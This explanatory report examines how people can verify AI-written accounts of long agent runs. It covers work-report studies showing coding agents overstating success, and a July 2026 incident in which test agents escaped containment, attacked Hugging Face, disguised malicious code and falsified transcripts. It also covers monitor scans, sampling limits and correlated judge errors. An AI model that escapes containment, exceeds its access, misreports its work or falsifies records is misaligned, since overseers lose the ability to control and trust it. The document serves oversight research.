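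Sanayei and colleagues also planted faults in 637 runs and kept a clean version of each. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. At those rates, if 1% of runs contained misbehavior, about a third of the flagged runs would contain it, roughly twice the share in the earlier example. Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones, though. In a separate test on 100 short runs by a personal assistant, with a median of 20 tool calls, Sauron cost about $3 a run, so checking 100,000 similar runs would cost around $300,000.

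### Agents' reports on their own work

Many people read only the agent's own report of what it did and never open a trace or use a separate judge. The agent can write this report without rereading its trace, and nobody else has to check the report before it reaches the user.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs in SWE-chat. Of the collection's 5,851 coding sessions, 5,115 had both a report and a log that the researchers could compare. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A language model that saw only the report did badly at estimating how many actions of each kind the agent had taken, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

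These figures mainly show that reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions couldn't have scored above 7%, even if one claim described many actions, such as "I updated all 12 files". A reader doesn't need to know about every file the agent opened, and the count doesn't distinguish important omissions from trivial ones.

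Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were unsupported. Simple rules settled 45% of the claims, and a judge model decided most of the others. By this method, 35% of the claims were unsupported by the log. But a person who checked 99 of the model's decisions agreed with only 56% of them. The model had accepted 66 of those claims, and the person accepted 36. After allowing for chance, agreement was 0.185 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they draw no conclusion from the 35%. Their study shows that the reports leave out a great deal, but it does not show how often the reports are false.

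Another of their findings doesn't depend on that judge. When an agent kept to its plan, its report followed the log's order of actions. The further the agent departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. The report could therefore mislead readers about how the work was done in the sessions where the agent changed course.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents' reports contain enough information to answer questions about the agents' work. They wrote 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks, including questions about what had failed and which risks remained, and had a language model answer them from different records.

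| What the model could read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown on the agent's terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

In one task, the agent had noticed that changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices, but its reports didn't explain this. The comparison somewhat favors the full record, because Xu and colleagues kept only questions that the full record could at least partly answer. But the gap was still 36 percentage points for questions that two other models classified as relevant to a supervisor.

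Human reviewers found that reports more often mentioned the relevant matter in too little detail to answer the question than left it out entirely. New reports of the same length, written with access to the full record, raised the score by only about eight points. When Xu and colleagues asked the agents the questions directly, the agents answered 93.6% correctly. Supervisors can therefore learn much more by questioning agents than by reading their reports, but they need to know what to ask.

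Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 coding-agent reports from SWE-chat by hand. One researcher compared each report with the record of the work, and another verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%).

This is about 20 times the rate of severe overselling that Zhang's judge found in the same collection. The figures differ because Yang and colleagues counted any claim that was wrong or went beyond the evidence, including a miscounted to-do list, while Zhang's figure covers only blatant or seriously harmful cases. Users can therefore expect frequent small errors but only rare cases of serious deception.

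Most of these errors probably exaggerate success. Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent reported "Done" after combining two versions of a program and passing 225 tests, but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the user never received it. A reviewer who looked only at the test results would have believed the report.

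A judge model can catch many of these claims if it is told what to look for. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records behind them, and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With guidance based on errors the team had already studied, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same team wrote the guidance and labeled the reports, so the improvement may be smaller for people who define unfaithful claims differently.

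*AgentSWE* (2026) describes a test in which coding agents built or improved other agents, then reported on their work. The records did not support nine of the reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. In another 21 reports, the agents said that the work was unfinished or had failed, and the records contradicted none of these. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer with little time should check claims of success first.

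## Two AI-assisted reconstructions of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had exchanged messages through a shared software store. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed the attack. Two groups of investigators then had to reconstruct the intrusion from more records than they had time to read, and both used language models for most of the reading.

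### Hugging Face's log of actions

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, three days after the attack ended. The company used AI analysis agents to search and interpret its entire log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The agents put together a timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The disclosure doesn't describe any check on the agents' findings, so it is better evidence of their speed than of their accuracy.

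Hugging Face first tried commercial models that run on their providers' servers. The providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the real attack commands that filled the log. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

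A fuller timeline followed in late July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes its summary. The agents had used a machine outside both companies as a base, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while stopping the attack. From these logs, its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and July 13. They matched the actions with records from Hugging Face's own servers, so part of the timeline rests on two separate sets of records. GLM-5.2 also decoded most of the commands that the agents had encrypted.

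The investigators grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, or fewer than three actions per cluster. At one minute per cluster, one person would need about 105 hours to review them. That is feasible for a small team but far too slow for a company that has to decide within hours which passwords to replace.

Hugging Face could not trace the attack to its origin. Its backward trace ended at the outside machine, and the earlier part of the path was in OpenAI's records. On July 16 it still didn't know which model had driven the agents. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

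### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also had the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) learned from these transcripts during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about matters such as the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and any attempts at concealment. OpenAI chose the period they studied and could remove confidential details from their report.

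They worked mainly from two sets of records. One was a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to send. Once reassembled, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, many several million tokens long. Reading them would probably take longer than the 65,000 hours estimated earlier, which assumed one million tokens per transcript.

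The investigators gave most of the reading to analysis agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often managed many sub-agents. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute. OpenAI provided the computing for free. It was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. The investigators took no payment.

GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript, section by section, for a particular behavior, such as trying to alert a human. It listed the most relevant entries in each section, explained them and rated them from 1 to 5. Another analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, consulted some of the transcripts and wrote a summary. The investigators read summaries and checked selected passages themselves.

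They ran twelve such searches on the full set but didn't have time to read much of the output from some of them, including the one on how agents organized themselves into teams. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages in total. At 500 words a page and 250 words a minute, reading a thousand pages takes about 33 hours, not counting the time to check them against the transcripts.

The investigation had been planned as a single visit, but gaps in the data led to two more.

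| Visit | Transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | No confident conclusions; the full message board arrived late on the last day |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | A test showed that most of the activity related to the attack was missing |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | The investigators could identify the author of nearly every message they sampled |

### Linking messages to the agents that wrote and read them

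The copy of the message board contained the messages but no reliable record of who had written or read them. Agents signed their messages with names they made up, and any agent could post under any name. To find out who had influenced whom, the investigators had to reconstruct the missing part of a provenance graph.

They did this by searching the transcripts. An agent posted a message by making a tool call, so the text normally appears in that call. If another agent read the message, the text appears in one of its tool results. Together, these matches give a path through the graph:

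writer's tool call → message → reader's next steps.

GPT-5.6 Sol built a large collection of such links. In each section of a transcript, it picked the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important the agent had read, and noted identifiers for matching the two. The collection covered about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, more than the board held, probably because it included some duplicates and messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

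The model also rated how much each message had changed what its reader did next. The ratings were meant to distinguish messages the readers had depended on from those they had only received, but they are only a model's judgment. A context-removal test would be stronger evidence, but the investigators couldn't run one for most of the agents because about 95% of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since locked away.

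The links helped distinguish copying from coincidence. On the evening of July 9, an agent created a mailbox, a folder where other agents could leave it messages. About five hours later, another agent did the same. The second agent's reasoning treated the idea as new, and Wijk and colleagues think it invented the mailbox independently, although the order suggests imitation. In a later case, an agent inspected another's mailbox seven minutes after it appeared and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention.

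The investigators could also trace forward. One agent had assigned work to many others, which passed some of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that led back to that coordinator.

Other links are less certain. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agent that found working Hugging Face credentials was following another agent's request. They inferred this from a line in its reasoning about whom it should report to. They had left OpenAI's offices by the time they added this episode to the report, so they couldn't check the transcript again.

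### Putting the events in order

A backward trace also needs the time of each event. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but lacked timestamps for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not supply within the time and computing power available.

The investigators used moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example by running a command that prints the date. If an agent saw time t₁ and then, n transcript entries later, time t₂, the estimated time of the kth entry in between was

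t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁).

Suppose an agent saw the timestamps 14:00 and 14:30 with 60 entries between them. The estimate for the 20th entry is 14:10. If one slow tool call near the start took 20 minutes, the entry happened much later.

To test the method, the investigators hid a known time and estimated it from the other known times. Over about 139,000 trials, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the hidden time and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to be close together, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy over long stretches without any. OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and they matched the investigators' times to within a few minutes.

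Errors of this size hardly matter for an hour-by-hour history of the attack, but they matter more for determining which of two agents acted first when both did similar things within a minute of each other.

### Testing for missing transcripts

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search can miss agents that contributed in ways the investigators did not already know about, and the selected transcripts would not show how many were missing.

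The message board provided an independent check on how much of the activity was in the set. On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more closely and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some it had missed, OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

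OpenAI responded with a broader set that included every transcript from the hacking test between July 7 and July 13 in which either of the two models involved had mentioned the board's address in the form used in messages. The investigators drew another 100 messages and had an analysis agent search for the source of each.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact tool call | 93 |
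| Found the likely agent but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

In most of the six cases, the transcript ended too early or lost a section when the agent's container, the isolated environment where it ran commands, was reset to an earlier state. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity that week, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it. A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty in both figures.

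This is among the most convincing parts of the investigation. An analysis agent searched for matches, but a person can check one by comparing the text of a message with that of a tool call. The test could also produce an unwelcome result, as it did on the second visit.

It can't detect messages that never reached the board. Agents also communicated in other places, including other parts of the same software store and outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages agents exchanged through the store, and the investigators' scans suggest that only a small minority went anywhere else. Agents had also falsified parts of some of the records.

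### Mistakes by the analysis agents

Some of the analysis agents' mistakes were simple. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. When GPT-5.6 Sol searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, it returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

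Mistakes of interpretation were harder to catch. One of the agents in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as routine diagnostics. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive.

When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Both reviewers had adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, so the second opinion made the account less accurate. Wijk and colleagues worry that other summaries were too charitable in the same way, or made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

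The investigators also had no protection against their own analysis agents deliberately deceiving them. GPT-5.6 Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the analysis agents were reading long records of agents helping one another break rules. The investigators didn't notice any lies, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed them.

Better instructions reduced some of these problems, but Wijk and colleagues still think that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes and written clearer reports. They also say that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. The alternative was to read only a tiny part of the record. They are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand.

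If an analysis agent names the tool call that posted a message, a person can look up the call and catch any mistake. A finding that something rarely happened is much harder to check, because a person would have to look for cases the search missed. Wijk and colleagues report, for example, that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding their actions from people. GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript for such reasoning, but the investigators can't rule out that it missed stronger cases.

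### Where the accounts agree and disagree

Hugging Face worked mostly from the agents' actions, while METR and Redwood could also read their reasoning. The accounts broadly agree on what happened. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an article from noze, breaks down the company's figures by day and places about 44% of the actions on July 11, the same day that message board traffic peaked. These counts come from different records, so their agreement is good evidence that both are roughly right.

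The accounts differ on the intruder's motive. Hugging Face inferred that the intruder wanted to steal the solutions to its test. Wijk and colleagues found that most agents cared more about how the test was scored, because they already had a way to produce the answers but believed the scorer would reject them. The same actions fit either motive, so Hugging Face could hardly have determined the motive from its log. An agent's stated reasoning is not conclusive either, but here hundreds of agents discussed the scorer over several days and acted accordingly.

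Hugging Face's timeline also calls the intruder "the agent", whereas METR and Redwood counted about 700 participating agents. The agents all worked through the same outside machine, so they may have looked like one busy process to Hugging Face, much as a merged node in a grouped graph hides its members.

The two reconstructions also disagree, on a smaller point, about the credentials that an agent posted to the board on July 10. Wijk and colleagues write that the agent had found two that worked, while OpenAI says 14. Both quote the same line from the agent's reasoning, which mentions "multiple accounts" but gives no number. They may be counting different things, or one of them may be wrong. A reader could check if each figure linked to the tool result behind it.

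### OpenAI's and Anthropic's wider reviews

OpenAI's own investigation went back to training runs in May, when agents first left notes for one another. OpenAI adjusted automated monitors to catch more of the behavior that the incident had revealed, then used them for much of its review of the agents' reasoning, actions and final outputs. The security company CrowdStrike was among the outside advisers who helped validate the key findings.

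Adjusting a monitor in this way helps it find earlier examples of a known problem. This doesn't show that the monitor would have recognized the problem beforehand, or that it would recognize a different one.

People at OpenAI had seen some of the signs in time. A team noticed activity on the message board in late May. On June 27, after a security alert, staff worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the software store as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to be stopped. When the store failed a week later, the people leading the response did not know about the board or did not grasp its importance.

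In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). It rated two of them critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

Anthropic's reviews covered many more runs in less depth. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company said in July it had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that automated monitors read the transcripts of recent internal tests, looking for models that had escaped their test environments and for environments that staff had set up wrongly. The monitors found no escapes from Anthropic's own environments but several faulty setups that models had made use of.

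The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a larger scan, which identified four models that had reached the open internet. At one second per transcript, a person would need about 67 working years to look at all 481 million. Even if the scan wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 100,000, people would have about 4,800 false alarms to review. Such a scan suits a narrow question, such as whether a model contacted an outside address, but it would not have explained how 700 agents came to attack the same company.

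Anthropic tested a possible cause of one of its incidents by editing the transcript and running the model again, which METR and Redwood could not do. The model had been told it was in a simulation, which might have explained why it attacked a real system. When Anthropic made it clearer in the transcript that the system was real, the model still attacked, so the mistaken belief was probably not the whole explanation.

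Anthropic published that transcript, so outsiders can compare its interpretation with the record. For the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let METR and Redwood publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

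## Whether people can check an AI-written account

People who rely on an AI-written account of a long run need a way to check it without reading the whole trace. How well they can do this depends on the kind of claim, and an account of the firm's purchases might contain four kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | How a person can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Something happened | The approval agent read the order at 10:00 | Follow the source link |
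| Something is common or rare | Agents split 2% of large payments | Check a random sample |
| Nothing else happened | No other agent changed the supplier's bank details | No short check |
| An action amounted to something | The agents split the payments to avoid the second approval | Read the episode and judge it |

### Following source links

People often don't check linked statements, even though checking one may take only a minute. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. On every system, students' hover and click rates for references were below 25%, yet most satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5. An auditor with more at stake would presumably check more.

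What people see when they check also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people judged AI-generated answers about science articles, and 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

| Available to the reader | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
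|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | About 40% |

The last column is derived from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, at 81% to 86%, because people with the explanation accepted nearly all the correct answers as well as most of the wrong ones. The test put explanations at a disadvantage, since the model was instructed to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. A model that looked for mistakes might have helped more.

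A link may also lead to the wrong evidence. If an agent filtered a list of apartments by price, a link to the website may open the list without the filter. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool that restores the page as the agent saw it. In a test with 14 people, those who completed a task correctly did so faster with the tool. But the tool found only 86% of the pages needed to verify an answer, so a reader who saw only its selection could miss important evidence.

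Better displays seem to improve speed more reliably than accuracy. Eight people answered questions about agents' runs 38% faster with the display described in *AgentGUI* (2026) than with an existing one. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each. In the first, a participant believed an agent's log entry that it had put three items in an online shopping cart, but the cart held only two. With the team's final design, people found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident than with the old design.

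### What a random sample can show

A reviewer who wants to know how often an account is wrong can check some of its statements at random. Suppose that 100 statements contain no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. For a small error rate p, the sample needed is roughly 3/p.

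| Error rate to rule out | Random items needed, with no errors | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | About 100 | 3 hours |
| 1% | About 300 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | About 30,000 | 1,000 hours |

One error in 100 raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3% to about 4.7%. The coverage sample of Wijk and colleagues supports roughly this higher limit, because they could not identify the author of one message.

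Checking a sample of statements from the account can reveal false claims but not omissions. To estimate how much the account leaves out, the reviewer also has to sample events from the trace and look for them in the account. A person or a simple program should select the samples, because a model that chose its own test items could avoid the difficult ones.

Sampling works badly when the outcome depends on a single event. Suppose one message among a million events contains fraudulent bank details. A sample of 100 events has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it, and even a sample of 30,000 has only a 3% chance. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong in those 30,000, the trace could still contain about 100 such messages.

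Auditors can make large payments more likely to be selected by sampling dollars instead of payments. If a firm spends $1 million in a month and one fraudulent payment accounts for $50,000, 60 dollars drawn at random have a 95% chance of including at least one from that payment. But the message that caused the payment has no dollar value, so this method won't select it directly.

### Claims that nothing else happened

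To confirm that no other agent changed the bank details, a reviewer would have to check every event that might have changed them. If the log labels such changes, a query can list them all. Otherwise, the account gives the reviewer nothing to follow up.

Language models have trouble with missing information too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight ways of using a model as a judge to check medical notes against consultation transcripts. They paired each flawed note with a correct version. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%.

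Fox's team got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. A person can also check a note this way, since each step only involves looking for one known fact. One version still found only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

People seem less prone to this weakness, but they miss things too. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared AI-written summaries with the medical records behind them and found about half of the known omissions. Their findings and a tool's suggestions together covered 79% of the omissions. The clinicians had helped write the paper, so this is weak evidence about clinicians in general.

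Sorting through suggestions also takes time and requires judging what the account should have included. In a test of another such tool in *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions. At least one of them considered 141 clinically meaningful, but they agreed on only 71.

### Repeated queries, planted events and repeated judgments

If a count in an AI-written account came from a fixed query, another person can check it by running the query again. If the result matches, the number wasn't invented, but the query may still have been badly chosen or the log incomplete.

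A reviewer can estimate how much a model misses by planting known events in a copy of the trace. Suppose the reviewer adds 60 fake changes of bank details and the model finds 54, or 90%. If it also finds 18 real changes, a reasonable estimate of the real total is 18 / 0.9 = 20. Even if the model finds all 60, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 5% of similar changes.

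Planted events need to be similar to real ones, because they may otherwise be easier to find, and a test with fake bank details doesn't show whether the model would notice split payments. Planting realistic events is difficult. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

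A firm could use the same method to test its reviewers, by inserting false statements into some AI-written accounts and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as Irons and colleagues did with wrong answers.

Asking a model to repeat a judgment shows whether its answer is stable, but a model can make the same mistake every time. Repeating the question is more informative if an irrelevant detail is changed. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four older open-weight models choose the better of two answers, then swapped the order of the answers. The models changed their choice in 55% of cases.

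Written criteria can make judgments more consistent. Fox and colleagues had two models grade how serious omissions were. Without written criteria, their agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models, given written criteria, reached 0.66. Criteria can define what counts as serious, but a person still has to decide whether they are right. Someone who grades a few cases before seeing the model's answers is less likely to adopt its view of them.

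### Agreement between different models

A firm might use models from several developers to catch one another's mistakes, but this works well only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different developers.

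If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, a standard estimate of how many independent judges they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions. They were right on 91% of those and wrong on the other 9%, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

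Newer models are more accurate, but they still tend to be wrong about the same things. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two such models are each wrong 8% of the time, the chance that both are wrong is

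0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048.

The second model would therefore catch only about 40% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak models gave more independent votes but did not always make the majority vote more accurate. On one dataset, adding five weaker models and three Gemini models to the original three lowered its accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%. On a safety dataset, the same addition raised accuracy from 68.0% to 71.3%.

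People's errors may be less alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This makes a human check valuable even if the person is no more accurate than the model. But all these studies used short questions, so the correlations could differ for long traces.

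A firm whose agents all use one model can reduce favoritism by choosing another developer's model as auditor. Awuni and colleagues found that judges in all four model families tested favored answers from their own family, giving them 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges also favored their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Hall and Thompson have begun testing whether models can fairly audit others from the same company.

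### The argument for dependence on AI

These difficulties wouldn't matter much if people could do without AI-written accounts. The argument that they can't has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The trace of a long run is too long for people to read.
2. Other ways of shortening it leave too much to read or discard something important.
3. People therefore need a language model's account of the run.

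People can't read all of a trace as long as that of the 13-million-token run, but they don't always need to. Zhang and colleagues annotated 96 runs by web agents, which averaged 12 steps, and found that only about three steps per run were necessary to verify the answer. Those runs were short, though, and the annotators had to read every step to find the ones that mattered. People could still check a long trace if they had another way to find the relevant steps.

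People can check an AI-written account of many break-ins. Software without a language model has reduced traces to about 100 edges, and analysts have found the source of a database theft with 27 queries. These methods need a suspicious event to start from or something specific to search for. They work much less well when ordinary practice changes gradually or when the meaning of a message matters more than its connections. The claim about other methods is therefore true for open-ended questions but too strong as a general rule.

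Even if both premises are true, they don't fully support the conclusion. A model's account is another way of shortening the trace, and it can also be too long or omit something important. The analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation produced more than a thousand pages. The premises show only that people need some kind of help, which could mean one of three things.

| What the model does | What the person reads | The main risk |
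|---|---|---|
| Searches | The original events the model found | It may miss relevant events |
| Condenses | A summary instead of the events | The summary may omit or distort something |
| Judges | A verdict, such as "deceptive" or "harmless" | The person may accept a wrong interpretation |

Searching is the least worrying task to depend on a model for, because a person can read each result and reject the irrelevant ones, and planted events give some idea of how many the model misses. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read selected passages caught about twice as many wrong answers as people who read an explanation, which supports having a model search and a person read what it finds. Word matching was enough to find those passages, but a language model may be the only practical way to search a long trace of agents' reasoning.

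It is harder to avoid relying on an AI to condense the events when the relevant ones alone would take weeks to read. Relying on an AI's judgment is easier to avoid in important cases, because a person can read the events and decide. It becomes unavoidable when someone wants a verdict on each of 100,000 runs.

### Decision records

The main reply to the argument is that organizations can prevent their traces from becoming so hard to read. A human firm keeps purchase orders, approvals and minutes rather than a record of everything its employees think and say, and it often prevents one person from both approving and making a payment. A firm run by AI agents could likewise require a short, structured record of each important decision and limit what any one agent may handle.

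For the pump payment, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Pay the pump supplier $9,000 | The payment call |
| Documents supplied to the agent | Order, approval, supplier's bank details | The harness |
| Second approval, required above $5,000 | Given at 10:20 | The approval system |
| Last change to bank details | 02:10 the same day | The supplier database |
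| Supplier confirmed the change | No record | The call log |
| Reason for paying | "Order approved and details match" | The payment agent |

The fifth row would alert a reader to the fraud. Requiring the field lets readers see that the check is missing, much as a list of expected facts helped Fox's judges find omissions.

If the firm makes 100 purchases a month, with three decisions per purchase and 100 words per record, a person can read all 300 records in two hours, so no language model has to summarize them. Limiting each agent run to one purchase also shortens the trace behind each record. The payment run that handled 100 purchases had an 801-event trace. With one purchase per run, the trace would contain only the nine events about the pump, as long as the agents didn't also share memory or exchange other messages.

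These rules have drawbacks. An agent that sees one purchase at a time won't detect that two departments have ordered the same pump. Another agent could look for duplicates, but it would need to see more purchases, and its trace would be harder to read. Extra approvals and handovers also slow the work, and some tasks, such as research, are hard to divide into separate decisions.

The amount of reading also grows with the firm. At 10,000 decisions a day, the records would contain a million words and take 67 hours to read, which is full-time work for more than eight people. A firm that couldn't afford this would have to read only a sample, and could miss a decisive record, or let a model summarize them all.

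Someone also has to decide in advance which decisions and details to record. If agents split the $9,000 payment in two, each record could correctly show that no second approval was needed. Structured records would make it easier to search for split payments, but someone would still have to think of looking for them.

### Whether the records can be trusted

Agents may write decision records no more reliably than they write reports. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' reports with logs, the reports were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction. A structured format doesn't solve this by itself. In 535 sessions, agents stated their plans both in a task list and in prose, and the two versions matched poorly, scoring 0.275 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agents usually wrote the list early and the prose after reading some of the code, so a record that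 was accurate when written may be out of date.

The firm can reduce this problem by letting agents write as little of the record as possible. Wang and colleagues distinguish between how a record originates and how well it is protected against later changes. The harness can fill in the time, the amount and the documents it supplied. Only the agent can state its reason, so readers should treat the stated reason as a claim.

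To protect the records from changes, the firm can store them where agents can't edit them and link each one to the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ).

Here rᵢ is the new record, and H is a function that turns its input into a short code. If someone edits an old record, its code and all the later ones no longer match. Someone outside the agents' reach has to keep a copy of the latest code, because otherwise an intruder could recalculate all the codes. Wang and colleagues found reports of this kind of protection for only a few systems. The protection also doesn't help if a record was false from the start.

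The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify or delete them. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries, although all the ones they found were small tests and easy to spot. Agents that expect people to judge them by their decision records may have a similar reason to falsify those records. The firm therefore needs to compare some records with evidence its agents don't control, such as bank statements or the supplier's own invoices.

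No published experiment seems to have tested whether people can reconstruct an AI-run firm's decisions from records like these. Such records would probably work best for routine matters such as purchases, where the firm knows in advance what should happen. They would have been much less useful for the Hugging Face attack, because the agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had meant to create. To investigate an attack like that, people would still need the full traces and probably a language model to search them.
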